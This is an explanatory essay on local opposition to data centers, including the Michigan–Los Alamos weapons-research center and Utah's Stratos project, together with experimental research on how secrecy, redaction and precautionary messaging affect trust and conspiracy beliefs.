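The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists built the first atomic bombs, plan a $1.25 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township, near Ann Arbor. They announced it in 2024, and in November 2026 the university's regents voted 7–1 to approve $785 million in construction costs, according to *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026). The center would draw 50 megawatts at first and perhaps 100 later, compared with 300 megawatts for the first phase in Boyce, Louisiana. Residents worry about electricity bills and the Huron River, but they also dispute what the center is for and what to call it.

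In March 2026 the university maintained that it was "not building a commercial data center", as Michigan Public reported in *U of M purchases 124 acres in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). By November, Giella found, it was saying that the project was a "computing and research hub", not a data center. The first claim is defensible because the university does not plan to sell computing like a cloud company, but the project is a data center in the ordinary sense of the term. At a town hall in September, residents complained that it was a data center by a different name. According to Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026), they cursed and insulted the officials on the panel while the project's leader tried to explain why the university needed it.

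The university also stressed science and medicine, telling Michigan Public (2026) that it would use its share of the computing for work such as drug discovery and brain tumor analysis. That is probably true, but the university's share is small. News From The States reports that about 50,000 of the building's almost 300,000 square feet would go to the university's unclassified research and most of the rest to Los Alamos. Floor space is an imperfect measure of computing, but residents who heard mainly about brain tumors would have misunderstood what most of the building was for.

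Los Alamos was more direct about its own part. At an open house in January 2026, a student newspaper asked Patrick Fitch, one of the laboratory's deputy directors, whether it intended to support nuclear weapons research there. "The short answer is yes," he said, according to The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center* (2026). Weapons laboratories use simulations to study how a warhead behaves without exploding one. Michigan News Source reported that Fitch also said one of the computers would process "secret restricted data", so residents won't be able to inspect that part of the workload.

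In June, the office of the local congresswoman, Debbie Dingell (2026), sent the university a list of questions, the first of which was whether the data center would be used to produce nuclear weapons. The University of Michigan (2026) answered "No" in July, and said the facility would neither produce nor store them. This is consistent with Fitch's answer, because simulating a weapon is different from making one. But someone who read only the headline answers would have seen a "yes" in January and a "no" in July, and might reasonably have concluded that one of the institutions was lying. In its July letter, the university also conceded that the lack of definite technical details had added to the community's uncertainty.

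Opponents used Fitch's answer in a residents' petition, *No Center for Weapons Research Facility in Washtenaw County*, which cites the laboratory's confirmation as a reason to move the project. In December, critics were calling the center a "Trojan horse" for nuclear research (Harb, 2026, *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a “Trojan Horse” for Nuclear Research*). The phrase is partly unfair, because Los Alamos had publicly admitted that purpose ten months before the regents voted. But it is easier to understand from people who attended the January open house, which some of them described to Planet Detroit (2026) as a sales pitch.

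More detail would not have reassured some opponents. Amber Fellows, a councilmember in the neighboring city of Ypsilanti, understood the center's purpose correctly and objected to it, telling 404 Media that nuclear weapons had directly affected her family in Japan. 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter* reports that the township's attorney, Douglas Winters, fears the center will make the township a target in a war. Nobody can say how likely that is, but his fear is about the consequences of an admitted use, so it doesn't depend on a conspiracy.

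Residents also have little power to act on what they have learned. Ypsilanti Township tells its residents that the university pays no property taxes and is exempt from township zoning, so the board's unanimous resolution against the project cannot stop it. Local officials rejected the university's offer of $5 million over five years for community partnerships. *‘We don't want your community benefits’* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that they vowed to keep fighting.

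The residents who suspected weapons research were right. Fitch's answer confirmed it, so opponents no longer had to persuade anyone that it was coming and could argue about whether the township should host it. Nobody surveyed residents before and after the answer, so we can't tell from this case whether it raised or lowered their trust in either institution.

### Stratos, and who approved it

In Utah, the argument over hidden purposes was mostly about opponents of the Stratos Project, a data center campus planned at 40,000 acres in Box Elder County. The project's best-known backer is Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that hundreds of people gathered in the county to protest the project's approval, which they said officials had pushed through without adequate consultation.

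The report that Richards cites attributes the project's approval to the county commissioners, while an NPR story, Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, says "a local planning council" approved it in early May. These may be two descriptions of the same vote or two steps in the process.

Utah also has a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority, which develops land connected with military bases. Its involvement in Stratos would give the "military base" theory some basis, but neither NPR nor Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* mentions any, so its role remains unconfirmed. If it did take part, its records should show what it approved. They would probably settle questions about land and taxes, but they would not establish that the armed forces intended to use the computing.

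None of the Utah residents who spoke to The New Republic mentioned surveillance or the military. Jared Spann was worried about water in a year of very poor snow, and complained that people "have had no say in any of this". Paul Oblock, who had never thought of himself as a climate activist, cited early estimates that the campus could raise local temperatures.

### The claim that China is behind the opposition

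After the approval, O'Leary told Fox News that his team had traced misinformation about Stratos to "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. He alleged that millions of dollars were flowing from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR found from the nonprofit's tax documents that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary had called his evidence "irrefutable" but later said he had "no evidence", and he now faces a defamation suit, according to Richards. O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

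Other wealthy or influential people made similar claims. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Il Foglio's *What if China were entirely to blame for the data centres?* (2026) lists several investors who agreed, including Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defense company Anduril. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, asked the FBI director and two presidential advisers for a briefing on the evidence. NPR noted that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory had money in AI.

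The best evidence of Chinese activity comes from OpenAI, which banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT over the winter to write posts against data centers. A private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments probably ran the accounts. The operators posed as Americans and complained about energy demand and rising electricity prices, but their posts got little attention. "The debate existed already," Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters. OpenAI needs data centers and would gain from blaming the opposition on China, so its conclusion that the campaign had little effect deserves some weight.

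Later findings qualify this slightly. In August, X removed a network of 200,000 Chinese accounts, some of which had posted about data centers and electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*. The network's size doesn't indicate how much of its output concerned data centers or how many Americans read it. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team "haven't found much". He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought foreign campaigns had no need for them because the people objecting were real.

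Much of the material industry groups cite is accurate reporting that foreigners have passed on. One example they gave Axios was a post from an account in Africa about failing water pressure near a Meta data center in Georgia, and it drew on stories like one in The New York Times. The groups admitted that they could not quantify how many posts came from China and its proxies. The threat-intelligence firm Alethea argued that foreign states were amplifying local fights, but Richards similarly objects that most of its examples repeated American journalism. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure any effect.

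Much like the theories about data centers, the China theory is part fact, part unverifiable and part unsupported. Chinese operators did post about data centers, but nobody can rule out or confirm secret payments, and O'Leary could not support the specific accusations. The theory also hurt its promoters' credibility somewhat. Dragu's *Data Center Gaslighting* (2026) attacked the claims in the same conservative magazine that printed DeWeese's surveillance theory. Raw Story's *'Gaslighting 101'* cites a report that the claims had emboldened opponents, including a three-time Trump voter.

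### Threats against officials

Some of the anger has become personal. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials as opposition has spread, and arrests of residents at public meetings. 404 Media mentions warnings from law enforcement about anti-technology extremism. In Amsterdam, activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data center under construction, according to Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*

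None of these accounts shows what the people responsible believed data centers were for. A man who threatens a councilmember may think she is helping to exterminate the town, or he may be furious about a land deal. The threats could still make disclosure harder. An official who has been threatened has a reason to avoid public meetings, and residents who don't know about the threat may mistake that for secrecy.

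### The National Data Center

Americans had a similar argument after a committee of social scientists proposed in 1965 that the federal government gather its statistical records in one place for researchers to use. Supporters of the plan, which became known as the National Data Center, wanted better statistics and said so. Critics in Congress and the press feared it would become a file on every citizen, and the government never built it. Arthur Miller, a law professor who wrote about privacy, called the proposals a "lightning rod for the vague feelings of discontent generated by the computer revolution".

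Opponents had a specific objection as well as the general unease that Miller's phrase suggests. To study how schooling affects earnings, for example, researchers must match different agencies' records of the same person. A center that could do that could also assemble a file on any individual, whatever its founders intended. The planners had disclosed the center's purpose, probably honestly, but they could not show that a later government would keep to it.

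Data centers may now attract discontent in the same way. In a survey experiment, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared reactions to a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant and a landfill. The University of Virginia researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but judge the whole AI industry when they judge a data center.

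### Reasonable suspicion

A conspiracy belief can be true. People in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, who suspected in 2024 that officials were secretly working with a giant company were right. Whether a suspicion is reasonable therefore depends on how the person came to it and what would change their mind, not on whether it involves a secret. The Ypsilanti residents who suspected weapons research knew that Los Alamos works on weapons, and they could ask a question that might have been answered no. Someone who believes Nvidia is implanting people has no such evidence and will probably take a denial as part of the plot. A reasonable suspicion can still be wrong. For example, a resident may have good grounds to fear that the police are using a local data center, even if its only tenant turns out to be a hospital.

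Companies and their defenders often fail to separate false claims about data centers from justified concerns. The Washington Examiner's *The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies* (2026) treats most of the opposition as a campaign of falsehoods. Luccioni and LaCroix, who criticize the industry, use the sociologists' term "moral panic" for public fear of AI but regard the underlying anxieties as genuine and justified. Some opponents of data centers also want to keep false claims out of their campaigns. Resilience's *Communities are winning the fight against AI data centers* (2026) warns campaigners that disinformation could divide them and advises them to stick to facts.

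A company that mixes up the two kinds of suspicion risks its credibility. Suppose an operator publishes a fact sheet that dismisses implants, population control and police surveillance as myths. A year later, a newspaper finds that one of the operator's tenants searches license-plate records for the police. The denial about implants was correct, but residents now have good reason to doubt everything else on the sheet, including its figures for water and noise. The operator would have done better to deny the implants flatly, name the tenants it could, and admit that it did not know what all of their customers were doing.

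## Does secrecy make people believe conspiracy theories, and does openness undo it?

Residents may respect an operator for admitting that it doesn't know what its tenants' customers are doing, or they may take the admission as proof that it is hiding something. Researchers have tested similar situations in experiments, mostly with information from governments and health authorities. Visible secrecy modestly increased conspiracy beliefs. Openness had more varied effects, and in one large study it raised trust but lowered acceptance.

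### The same documents with and without black boxes

Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Classified or Coverup?*, tested how people react to partial disclosure by showing them government documents about TWA Flight 800. Investigators concluded that the plane exploded in July 1996 because vapor in a fuel tank ignited. According to a persistent theory, a US Navy missile hit the plane by accident and the government covered it up. The researchers chose this theory because it was widely known, but not so famous that most people had fixed views.

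In spring 2014 they recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read a short, balanced summary of the official account and the missile theory. About a third, chosen at random, then read three documents supporting the official account: a radio transcript, a summary of radar evidence and the conclusions of the accident report. Another third read the same documents with black boxes on them. The boxes covered only blank space, so both groups read the same words, but the boxes made it look as if the government had removed something. The control group read recipes from an old cookbook.

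Participants then rated how likely they found five statements, such as that the government was covering up the true cause. The researchers averaged the answers into a conspiracy-belief score from 1 to 6 and counted anyone above the midpoint as a believer. In August 2015 they repeated the experiment with 2,515 new people, but told those who got the redacted version that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security.

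| Group | Average score, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average score, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (recipes) | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without redactions | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with apparent redactions | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

In 2014, the black-box redactions raised conspiracy belief by 0.15 standard deviations, or six percentage points in the share of believers. They also raised it in 2015, even though readers then had a plausible explanation for the redactions. The 2015 increase was slightly smaller, but the difference between the two years could easily be chance.

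Partial disclosure worked less well than full disclosure but no worse than publishing nothing, which is encouraging for an institution that cannot publish everything. The redacted documents never left people more suspicious than the control group's recipes did. In 2014 the redactions removed about 70% of the documents' reassuring effect, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. In 2015 they removed about half, and the redacted documents still lowered conspiracy belief.

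The control group had also read that officials considered their documents thorough evidence, but never saw the documents. Residents of Boyce, Louisiana, were in a similar position when the data center's backers told them about a favorable environmental study. But the crowd in Boyce was angry because people had asked for the study and been refused. Nobody in the control group had that experience, so the experiment can't show how much an open refusal adds to suspicion.

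A cynical company might conclude that it should hide its omissions better, for instance by writing a summary with no blacked-out passages. That might work until a leak or a records request exposed the full version. The experiments did not test what happens then.

Unlike the redactions in the experiments, real ones often hide something. Nyhan (2016) compares his results with the controversy over 28 pages about the September 11 attacks that the US government withheld. Withholding them fueled claims that officials were suppressing evidence of Saudi complicity. The pages did concern alleged ties between the Saudi government and the hijackers, so people who guessed the subject were right, whether or not the pages proved complicity.

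The reason for secrecy may matter more when people judge whether it is legitimate. *Classified or Coverup?* measured only beliefs about the crash. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* used a survey experiment that varied the government's justification for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely. They were less tolerant when the aim was to avoid criticism at home. NDAs for data centers can serve either kind of purpose, since a company may want to keep land prices down, avoid a public hearing full of opponents, or both. Companies mention only the first purpose, so residents have to guess whether the second also applies.

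### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

The clearest evidence that trust and acceptance can move in opposite directions comes from research on COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen of Aarhus University in Denmark and his colleagues published experiments with more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American. The researchers registered their plans in advance, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, and others read specific information about its good or bad features.

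Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased support for conspiracy theories. If the result carries over to companies, a company that answers questions about its tenants with "we support innovation in your community" may be making the same mistake.

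Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long an institution needs people's trust. Aarhus University argues that openness helps when the authorities must ask people to be vaccinated again, or when the next health crisis comes. An operator planning several expansions in the same county is in a similar position, unlike a developer who plans to sell the site once it has a permit. The long-term benefit is an inference, though, because the experiments measured attitudes soon after people read the messages.

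Openness about uncertainty can also reduce trust. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped stating clearly that vaccines do not cause autism and began emphasizing that a link could not be ruled out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), by Robert Böhm and colleagues, tested the two versions on nearly 3,000 Americans. People who read the newer text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less. They were also more likely to accept conspiracy theories and other forms of science denial, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). The effect was similar across political affiliations, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

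Petersen's participants read about real drawbacks, whereas the CDC's new text exaggerated doubt about a question on which the evidence was fairly clear. The researchers recommend expressing only as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants. A data center operator following that advice would admit uncertainty about police customers but not about implants.

Proportionate warnings can also protect trust in an institution when things change. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 people figures for a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, some with a confidence interval, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. Stating the range did not make people doubt the figures or refuse the vaccine. When later results were worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence. A data center operator could similarly say at approval that tenants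 may change and which kinds it would accept. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) also found that presenting evidence openly did not reduce trust.

### When secrecy makes information look better

People may distrust an institution for keeping secrets and still be impressed by the secrets. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) describe a rule of thumb by which people infer that secret information is of higher quality. In one of their three experiments, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

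In another experiment, participants read two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They rated a paper more highly when the researchers presented it as secret. The researchers add in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people also think national security decisions are wiser when they are based on information labeled secret.

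This is consistent with the redaction experiments. Readers of the redacted documents could see only that something was missing, and wondered why, while readers of the secret papers could see the contents and had to judge their quality. If both results apply to data centers, a leaked memo marked "confidential" will seem more believable than the company's published fact sheet, even if the memo describes a plan that the company dropped. Similarly, a mayor who signs an NDA and hears a company's job forecasts in a private briefing may trust them more than the same forecasts in an advertisement.

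A government can sometimes benefit from revealing part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that unnamed officials can increase public support for the use of force by leaking selected facts about military action, because people infer that the operation is succeeding. It draws on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples. Companies should be wary of copying this. Many citizens want their own side to win a war and may accept that it must keep secrets from the enemy, whereas residents bargaining with a company over water and taxes may suspect that they are the ones it is keeping secrets from.

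### Transparency and trust across many studies

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2023) combined 436 effect sizes from 49 studies of government transparency. On average, transparency increased trust by a small but statistically significant amount (effect size 0.13), though results varied considerably between studies.

The average may also make transparency look better than it is. Ripamonti, in a thesis at Bocconi University, finds that observational studies often link transparency to greater trust in government, but often measure both using the same source. A woman who likes her mayor, for example, may tell a pollster that the mayor is both open and trustworthy, even if she has never read a council document. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who sees the information, and the results are more mixed. Villeneuve, Heide and Mugellini (2025), in *Understanding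 Transparency Failures*, also note studies in which transparency had drawbacks or adverse effects.

One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that people value access to information more than the information itself. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) tested this idea in two survey experiments in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, but they describe the findings as "unexpected" in the subtitle, so it would be unwise to rely on the idea. If it were right, West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana could have gained trust by posting its data center contracts online even if few residents read them.

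Who publishes the information probably also matters. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?* combines 461 effect sizes from 75 studies of published data on public bodies' performance. The effects on people's attitudes and behavior were positive overall, and tended to be stronger when a third party supplied the data. Good news also worked better than bad. A data center's water-use figures might therefore persuade more people if a county or utility published them instead of the operator.

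### HAARP opens its gates

The High-frequency Active Auroral Research Program (HAARP) is a field of 180 radio antennas, each 72 feet tall, near Gakona, Alaska. Scientists use it to send radio waves into the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and study what happens there. The military bought the site in 1989 for a radar it never built, according to Rozell's *An attempt to demystify the mysterious*. It began building HAARP in the early 1990s and kept the site largely closed to the public. Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez later said the United States had used HAARP to cause the 2010 Haiti earthquake, and Jesse Ventura, a former governor of Minnesota, claims it can control minds, according to Homer News' *HAARP opens doors, but some minds prove hard to change* (2018).

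The Air Force transferred HAARP to the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2015. The university held its first open house the next summer, hoping people would "see the actual science", according to Anchorage Daily News' *HAARP's new owner holds open house* (2016). About 260 people came in August 2018 to walk among the antennas and question the staff. Fallen, a HAARP scientist, also announced on social media when the transmitter would run and at what frequency. During one four-day campaign, his Twitter account and website drew 10,000 unique visitors, and he found the public's interest broader and more positive than he had thought, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *HAARP research attracts conspiracies, misunderstandings*.

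The HAARP open houses seem to have attracted mostly people who did not need persuading. Most visitors in June 2025 came for the science, according to KUAC's *HAARP researchers want you to know they're just normal Alaskans* (2025). KUAC put the crowd at about a hundred, while the UAF Geophysical Institute's *Fifth HAARP Open House is one for the books* reports more than 300. Either figure is tiny compared with the number of people who read about HAARP online.

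A visit did not convince everyone either. Al Zehelski, an Army veteran, went to the first open house but still believed two years later that "we're not getting the whole truth". Bob McCoy, then the head of the university institute that runs HAARP, said that the atmosphere is transparent to HAARP's signals, so they cannot change the weather, and that their frequency is far too high to interfere with the brain's electrical signals. But visitors who can't check the physics have to take his word for it.

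The main theories have survived ten years of openness. In 2024 the activist Laura Loomer accused HAARP of creating a blizzard to hurt Donald Trump in the Iowa caucuses. That May, dozens of social media posts credited it with auroras that a solar storm had caused, as Science Feedback explained. In 2026, social media users blamed it for earthquakes in Venezuela, according to Euronews' *What is HAARP and can it cause earthquakes?* (2026). KUAC mentions people who think it traps souls or is trying to reverse the Earth's magnetic poles. Staff occasionally receive credible threats, so at the 2025 open house most wore buttons asking visitors not to photograph them.

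Jessica Matthews, the director, is an Air Force veteran whose first instinct was to say nothing, according to Longreads' summary of an article by the journalist Kaitlyn Tiffany. She decided that this was "not the right answer". That the theories persist doesn't prove her wrong, because nobody knows how many people would believe them if the site had stayed closed to the public. The open houses could also have improved relations with neighbors without affecting what strangers in other countries post after an earthquake.

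One suspicion about HAARP has turned out to be partly right. In September 2026 the US military used the HAARP transmitter, with receivers hundreds of miles away in Cold Bay, to detect aircraft beyond the horizon. The military itself announced the test in October, according to Alaska News' *Military test used HAARP and Cold Bay receivers to detect aircraft* (2026). It was the last in a three-year series on how to monitor areas that Alaska's existing radars cannot reach. McCoy's 2018 statement that HAARP is not a weapon still holds, since detecting an aircraft does not harm it. But a visitor who left an open house believing that HAARP was only for civilian science would have been mistaken. The announcement was also only a partial disclosure, because it did not give the distance to the aircraft.

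### How secrecy and disclosure can feed a theory

People may fill gaps in information with guesses. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% reported that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 61% felt that key information was missing, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. People are not always good at explaining their doubts, but the 91% figure suggests that a disclosure nobody understands can leave a gap too. This matters for data centers, which many people understand only vaguely.

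People may also treat secrecy as a sign of guilt. Nyhan and colleagues expected readers to reason that a government that blacks out part of a document must have something to hide. Their results fit this idea but do not prove it, because readers could also have been guessing at what the blacked-out text said. Readers also became more suspicious about the crash itself. In 2014, the blacked-out text raised belief in a cover-up by 0.27 points and belief that a missile hit the plane by almost as much (0.23 points), although the documents contained no new evidence of a missile.

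Disclosure can also draw attention to a theory that people had not heard of or had forgotten. The redaction experiments cannot measure this because every participant read about the missile theory first. Studies of precautionary messages about mobile phone masts test it more directly. HAARP suggests it could also happen if an operator announces when its equipment will run, because believers can match those dates with storms and earthquakes, and some will coincide by chance.

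Finally, the black boxes did not have a consistently different effect on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, although people who distrust an institution may interpret anything it publishes as part of the plot. Before the experiment, Nyhan and colleagues measured this inclination by asking whether a small, secretive group decides much of what happens in the world, and whether politics is a struggle between good and evil. In the control groups, people who tended to agree scored 0.67 points higher on conspiracy belief in 2014 and 0.80 points higher in 2015, several times the effect of the boxes. In 2014, the boxes had an effect of about 0.13 points on people more inclined to believe in conspiracies and 0.28 points on people less inclined. In 2015, the effects were 0.17 and 0.06 points. Neither year's difference was statistically significant.

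Prior distrust had a large effect on how suspicious people were to begin with, but visible redactions made less suspicious people more suspicious too, which is evidence against the idea that only people who already believe in conspiracies care about secrecy. Zehelski's reaction to the open house is better evidence that distrust can persist despite new facts, though he is only one visitor. He acknowledged that the site was open to the public but still thought there was a lot people weren't being told about it.

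### From an online survey to a building next door

The redaction experiments involved an accident that had happened 18 years earlier, and participants had no home, water supply or tax bill at stake. They answered immediately after reading, so the results do not show whether the effect lasts. A data center dispute can last for years, while residents argue with each other, attend meetings and hear the cooling fans. Only 3% to 4% of participants were 60 or older.

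Participants also spent almost five minutes reading the documents, which few residents would do with an operator's report. If 500 of a town's 10,000 adults read a redacted report and the six-point effect held exactly, the redactions would create about 30 extra believers. Other residents would hear about the redactions from neighbors or the local news. Nyhan and colleagues expect such coverage to have a stronger effect than reading the documents, and think real redactions would raise more suspicion than their artificial ones. Both predictions are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

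Most of the evidence also concerns public bodies. People may expect a company to keep some commercial secrets and so be less alarmed when it does. They may also be less willing to believe its good news, since the company profits if they do. The experiments with vaccines and plane crashes can't show which effect would be stronger.

The official account of Flight 800 was also true as far as anyone has shown, so full disclosure was bound to help it. An operator's records may confirm part of what residents suspect, as when Los Alamos confirmed that it would support weapons research in Ypsilanti Township. Petersen's vaccine experiments are a better guide to such cases because the disclosed facts were unwelcome. But people who learned about the vaccine's drawbacks could refuse it. A resident who learns that the local data center serves the police cannot opt out alone, so lower acceptance is more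 likely to lead to a fight over the permit. That fight could undo some of the trust the company had gained by being honest.

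## What happened when people were told more about mobile phone masts?

Residents cannot opt out of a nearby phone mast, just as they cannot opt out of a data center. Masts have caused local disputes for decades, and governments have tried to calm these disputes by taking precautions, publishing information and involving residents. Researchers who tested these measures found that they did little to increase trust or acceptance, and that announcing precautions sometimes made people feel less safe.

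### Why governments chose precaution

Phones and masts communicate by radio waves, which are a type of electromagnetic field. Strong fields heat the body, so most countries apply exposure limits recommended by the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body. Research has not established any harm below these limits, though some uncertainty remains, especially about heavy phone use over many years. In a 2010 survey of 27 European countries, 46% of people were fairly or very concerned about the health risks of electromagnetic fields. The figure ranged from 16% in Denmark to 81% in Greece, according to *Exposure Perception as a Key Indicator of Risk Perception and Acceptance*.

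Britain's government appointed an expert inquiry to "keep ahead of public anxiety", in the words of its public health minister, Tessa Jowell. The inquiry's Stewart Report (2000) found that the balance of evidence showed no harm, but recommended a precautionary approach until scientists knew more. Newspapers demanded to know whether phones were safe, and critics said the precautions had created unnecessary alarm. Wardman and Lofstedt argue in *Anticipating or Accommodating to Public Concern* that the worry partly predated the government's action, because residents campaigning against one local mast had already helped make health a national issue. As with NDAs for data centers, it is hard to tell how much of the distrust existed beforehand.

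### One extra sentence about precautions

Announcing a precaution might make people feel safer because they trust the authorities more, or it might make them infer that there is a danger. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this on students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria.

In October 2003, 246 people with a median age of 24 read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for electromagnetic fields. It mentioned a debate about the risks and reported ICNIRP's view that the current limits protected the public adequately. One group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups read about one precaution:

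- ICNIRP recommended keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
- Many communities demanded that companies keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter where people are exposed for long periods.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. All three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened on average than the group that did not. The difference was statistically significant for the sensitive locations and the Swiss limits, but not quite for the advice to minimize exposure (p = 0.074). The three precautions had similar effects, although one was a binding national rule and another only a demand from local communities. Readers may have cared less about what the precaution was than that somebody thought it necessary.

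Half of the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. This made no detectable difference to how threatened they felt. Wiedemann and Schütz found the result surprising, since uncertainty is the reason for precaution, and suggested that one sentence might have been too weak to have an effect.

A March 2004 experiment tested a different kind of precaution with 84 new participants. Some read that "for precautionary reasons" many local authorities thought residents should be involved in choosing sites for masts. These readers did not feel significantly more threatened, but they had less trust that the public's health was protected (p = 0.021).

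The experiment tested the effect of reading about public participation, so its result is not evidence against participation itself. Participants had no say over a mast. They read one sentence saying that other people should have a say. That sentence began with "However" and came straight after ICNIRP's assurance that the limits were adequate, so a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean that local authorities doubted the assurance. With only 84 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real increase in perceived risk.

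### Weaker effects in larger studies

Precautions alarmed people less reliably than the Innsbruck results suggested. In *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) tested several kinds of precautionary information in an experiment across nine countries. The results differed between countries and only partly supported the idea that precautions raise perceived risk, and the effects were smaller than those found earlier. But the study did not support the hope that precautions reassure people either.

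One suggested explanation for the alarm was that the messages seem to contradict themselves by calling the limits safe and then advising people to reduce their exposure. Participants in an earlier British focus group had noticed this, and one said, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on." A precaution can therefore raise the same suspicion as a blacked-out passage in a partial disclosure, even when the authority has hidden nothing.

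Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tried to remove the contradiction. They divided 1,717 Australians into six groups that read different messages, or none. One version explained that the advice was for people who wished to reduce their exposure, and not a sign that scientists had found a danger. It had no effect on perceived risk. Another explained that the precautions work because exposure drops quickly with distance and a person's own phone contributes more of it than masts do. People who read this version thought phones were more dangerous if used without precautions, perhaps because learning that a headset greatly reduces exposure implies that calls without one involve much more. The basic precautionary advice did not raise perceived risk, so the original effect did not replicate.

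Most people would rather have masts outside residential areas, but *The impact of specific information provision on base station siting preferences* points out that this may expose people making calls to more radiation, because a phone usually has to transmit more strongly to reach a distant mast.

In the dissertation *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (2018), Böhmert, who led the Australian study, combined the available studies and found that precautionary recommendations did raise the perceived risk of phones and masts. The increase came mainly from people who were not generally anxious, perhaps because the advice was nothing new to anxious people, who were already worried. The recommendations did not make people feel more anxious at that moment, and Böhmert concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have further effects.

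He also looked for physical effects. Some people report headaches or fatigue near wireless equipment, but tests have found that they cannot tell whether a field is on. Expecting harm can produce symptoms, an effect called a nocebo response. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* (2018), Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues seated 137 people one at a time in a shielded room in Karlsruhe, Germany, in front of a fake wireless router. All read that devices within exposure limits had caused no established harm. About half also read official advice to reduce exposure, such as by using cables.

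The router then appeared to transmit for six two-minute periods. It emitted nothing, but 61% of participants believed at least once that they had felt the field. People who had read the advice believed so in 2.1 periods on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). They reported no significant increase in symptoms. People who already thought wireless devices were dangerous reported more symptoms, partly because they expected them. As in the experiments with redacted documents, existing beliefs mattered more than what people had just read.

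### Advice that people can follow themselves

Many of the early experiments described precautions that authorities take, such as stricter limits, while later ones mostly gave advice that readers could follow. This difference may explain some of the conflicting results, because people can act on advice, but they learn from a stricter limit only that someone else is worried.

Sandman, a risk communication consultant, made a similar prediction in *Because People Are Concerned*, a 2003 essay commissioned by the mobile company Vodafone. He argued that official precautions are more likely to alarm people than to calm them. He thought governments could reassure people better by offering a choice of voluntary measures, but he expected official warnings urging people to protect themselves to backfire too. He drew mainly on his experience and said he had found little research on the question.

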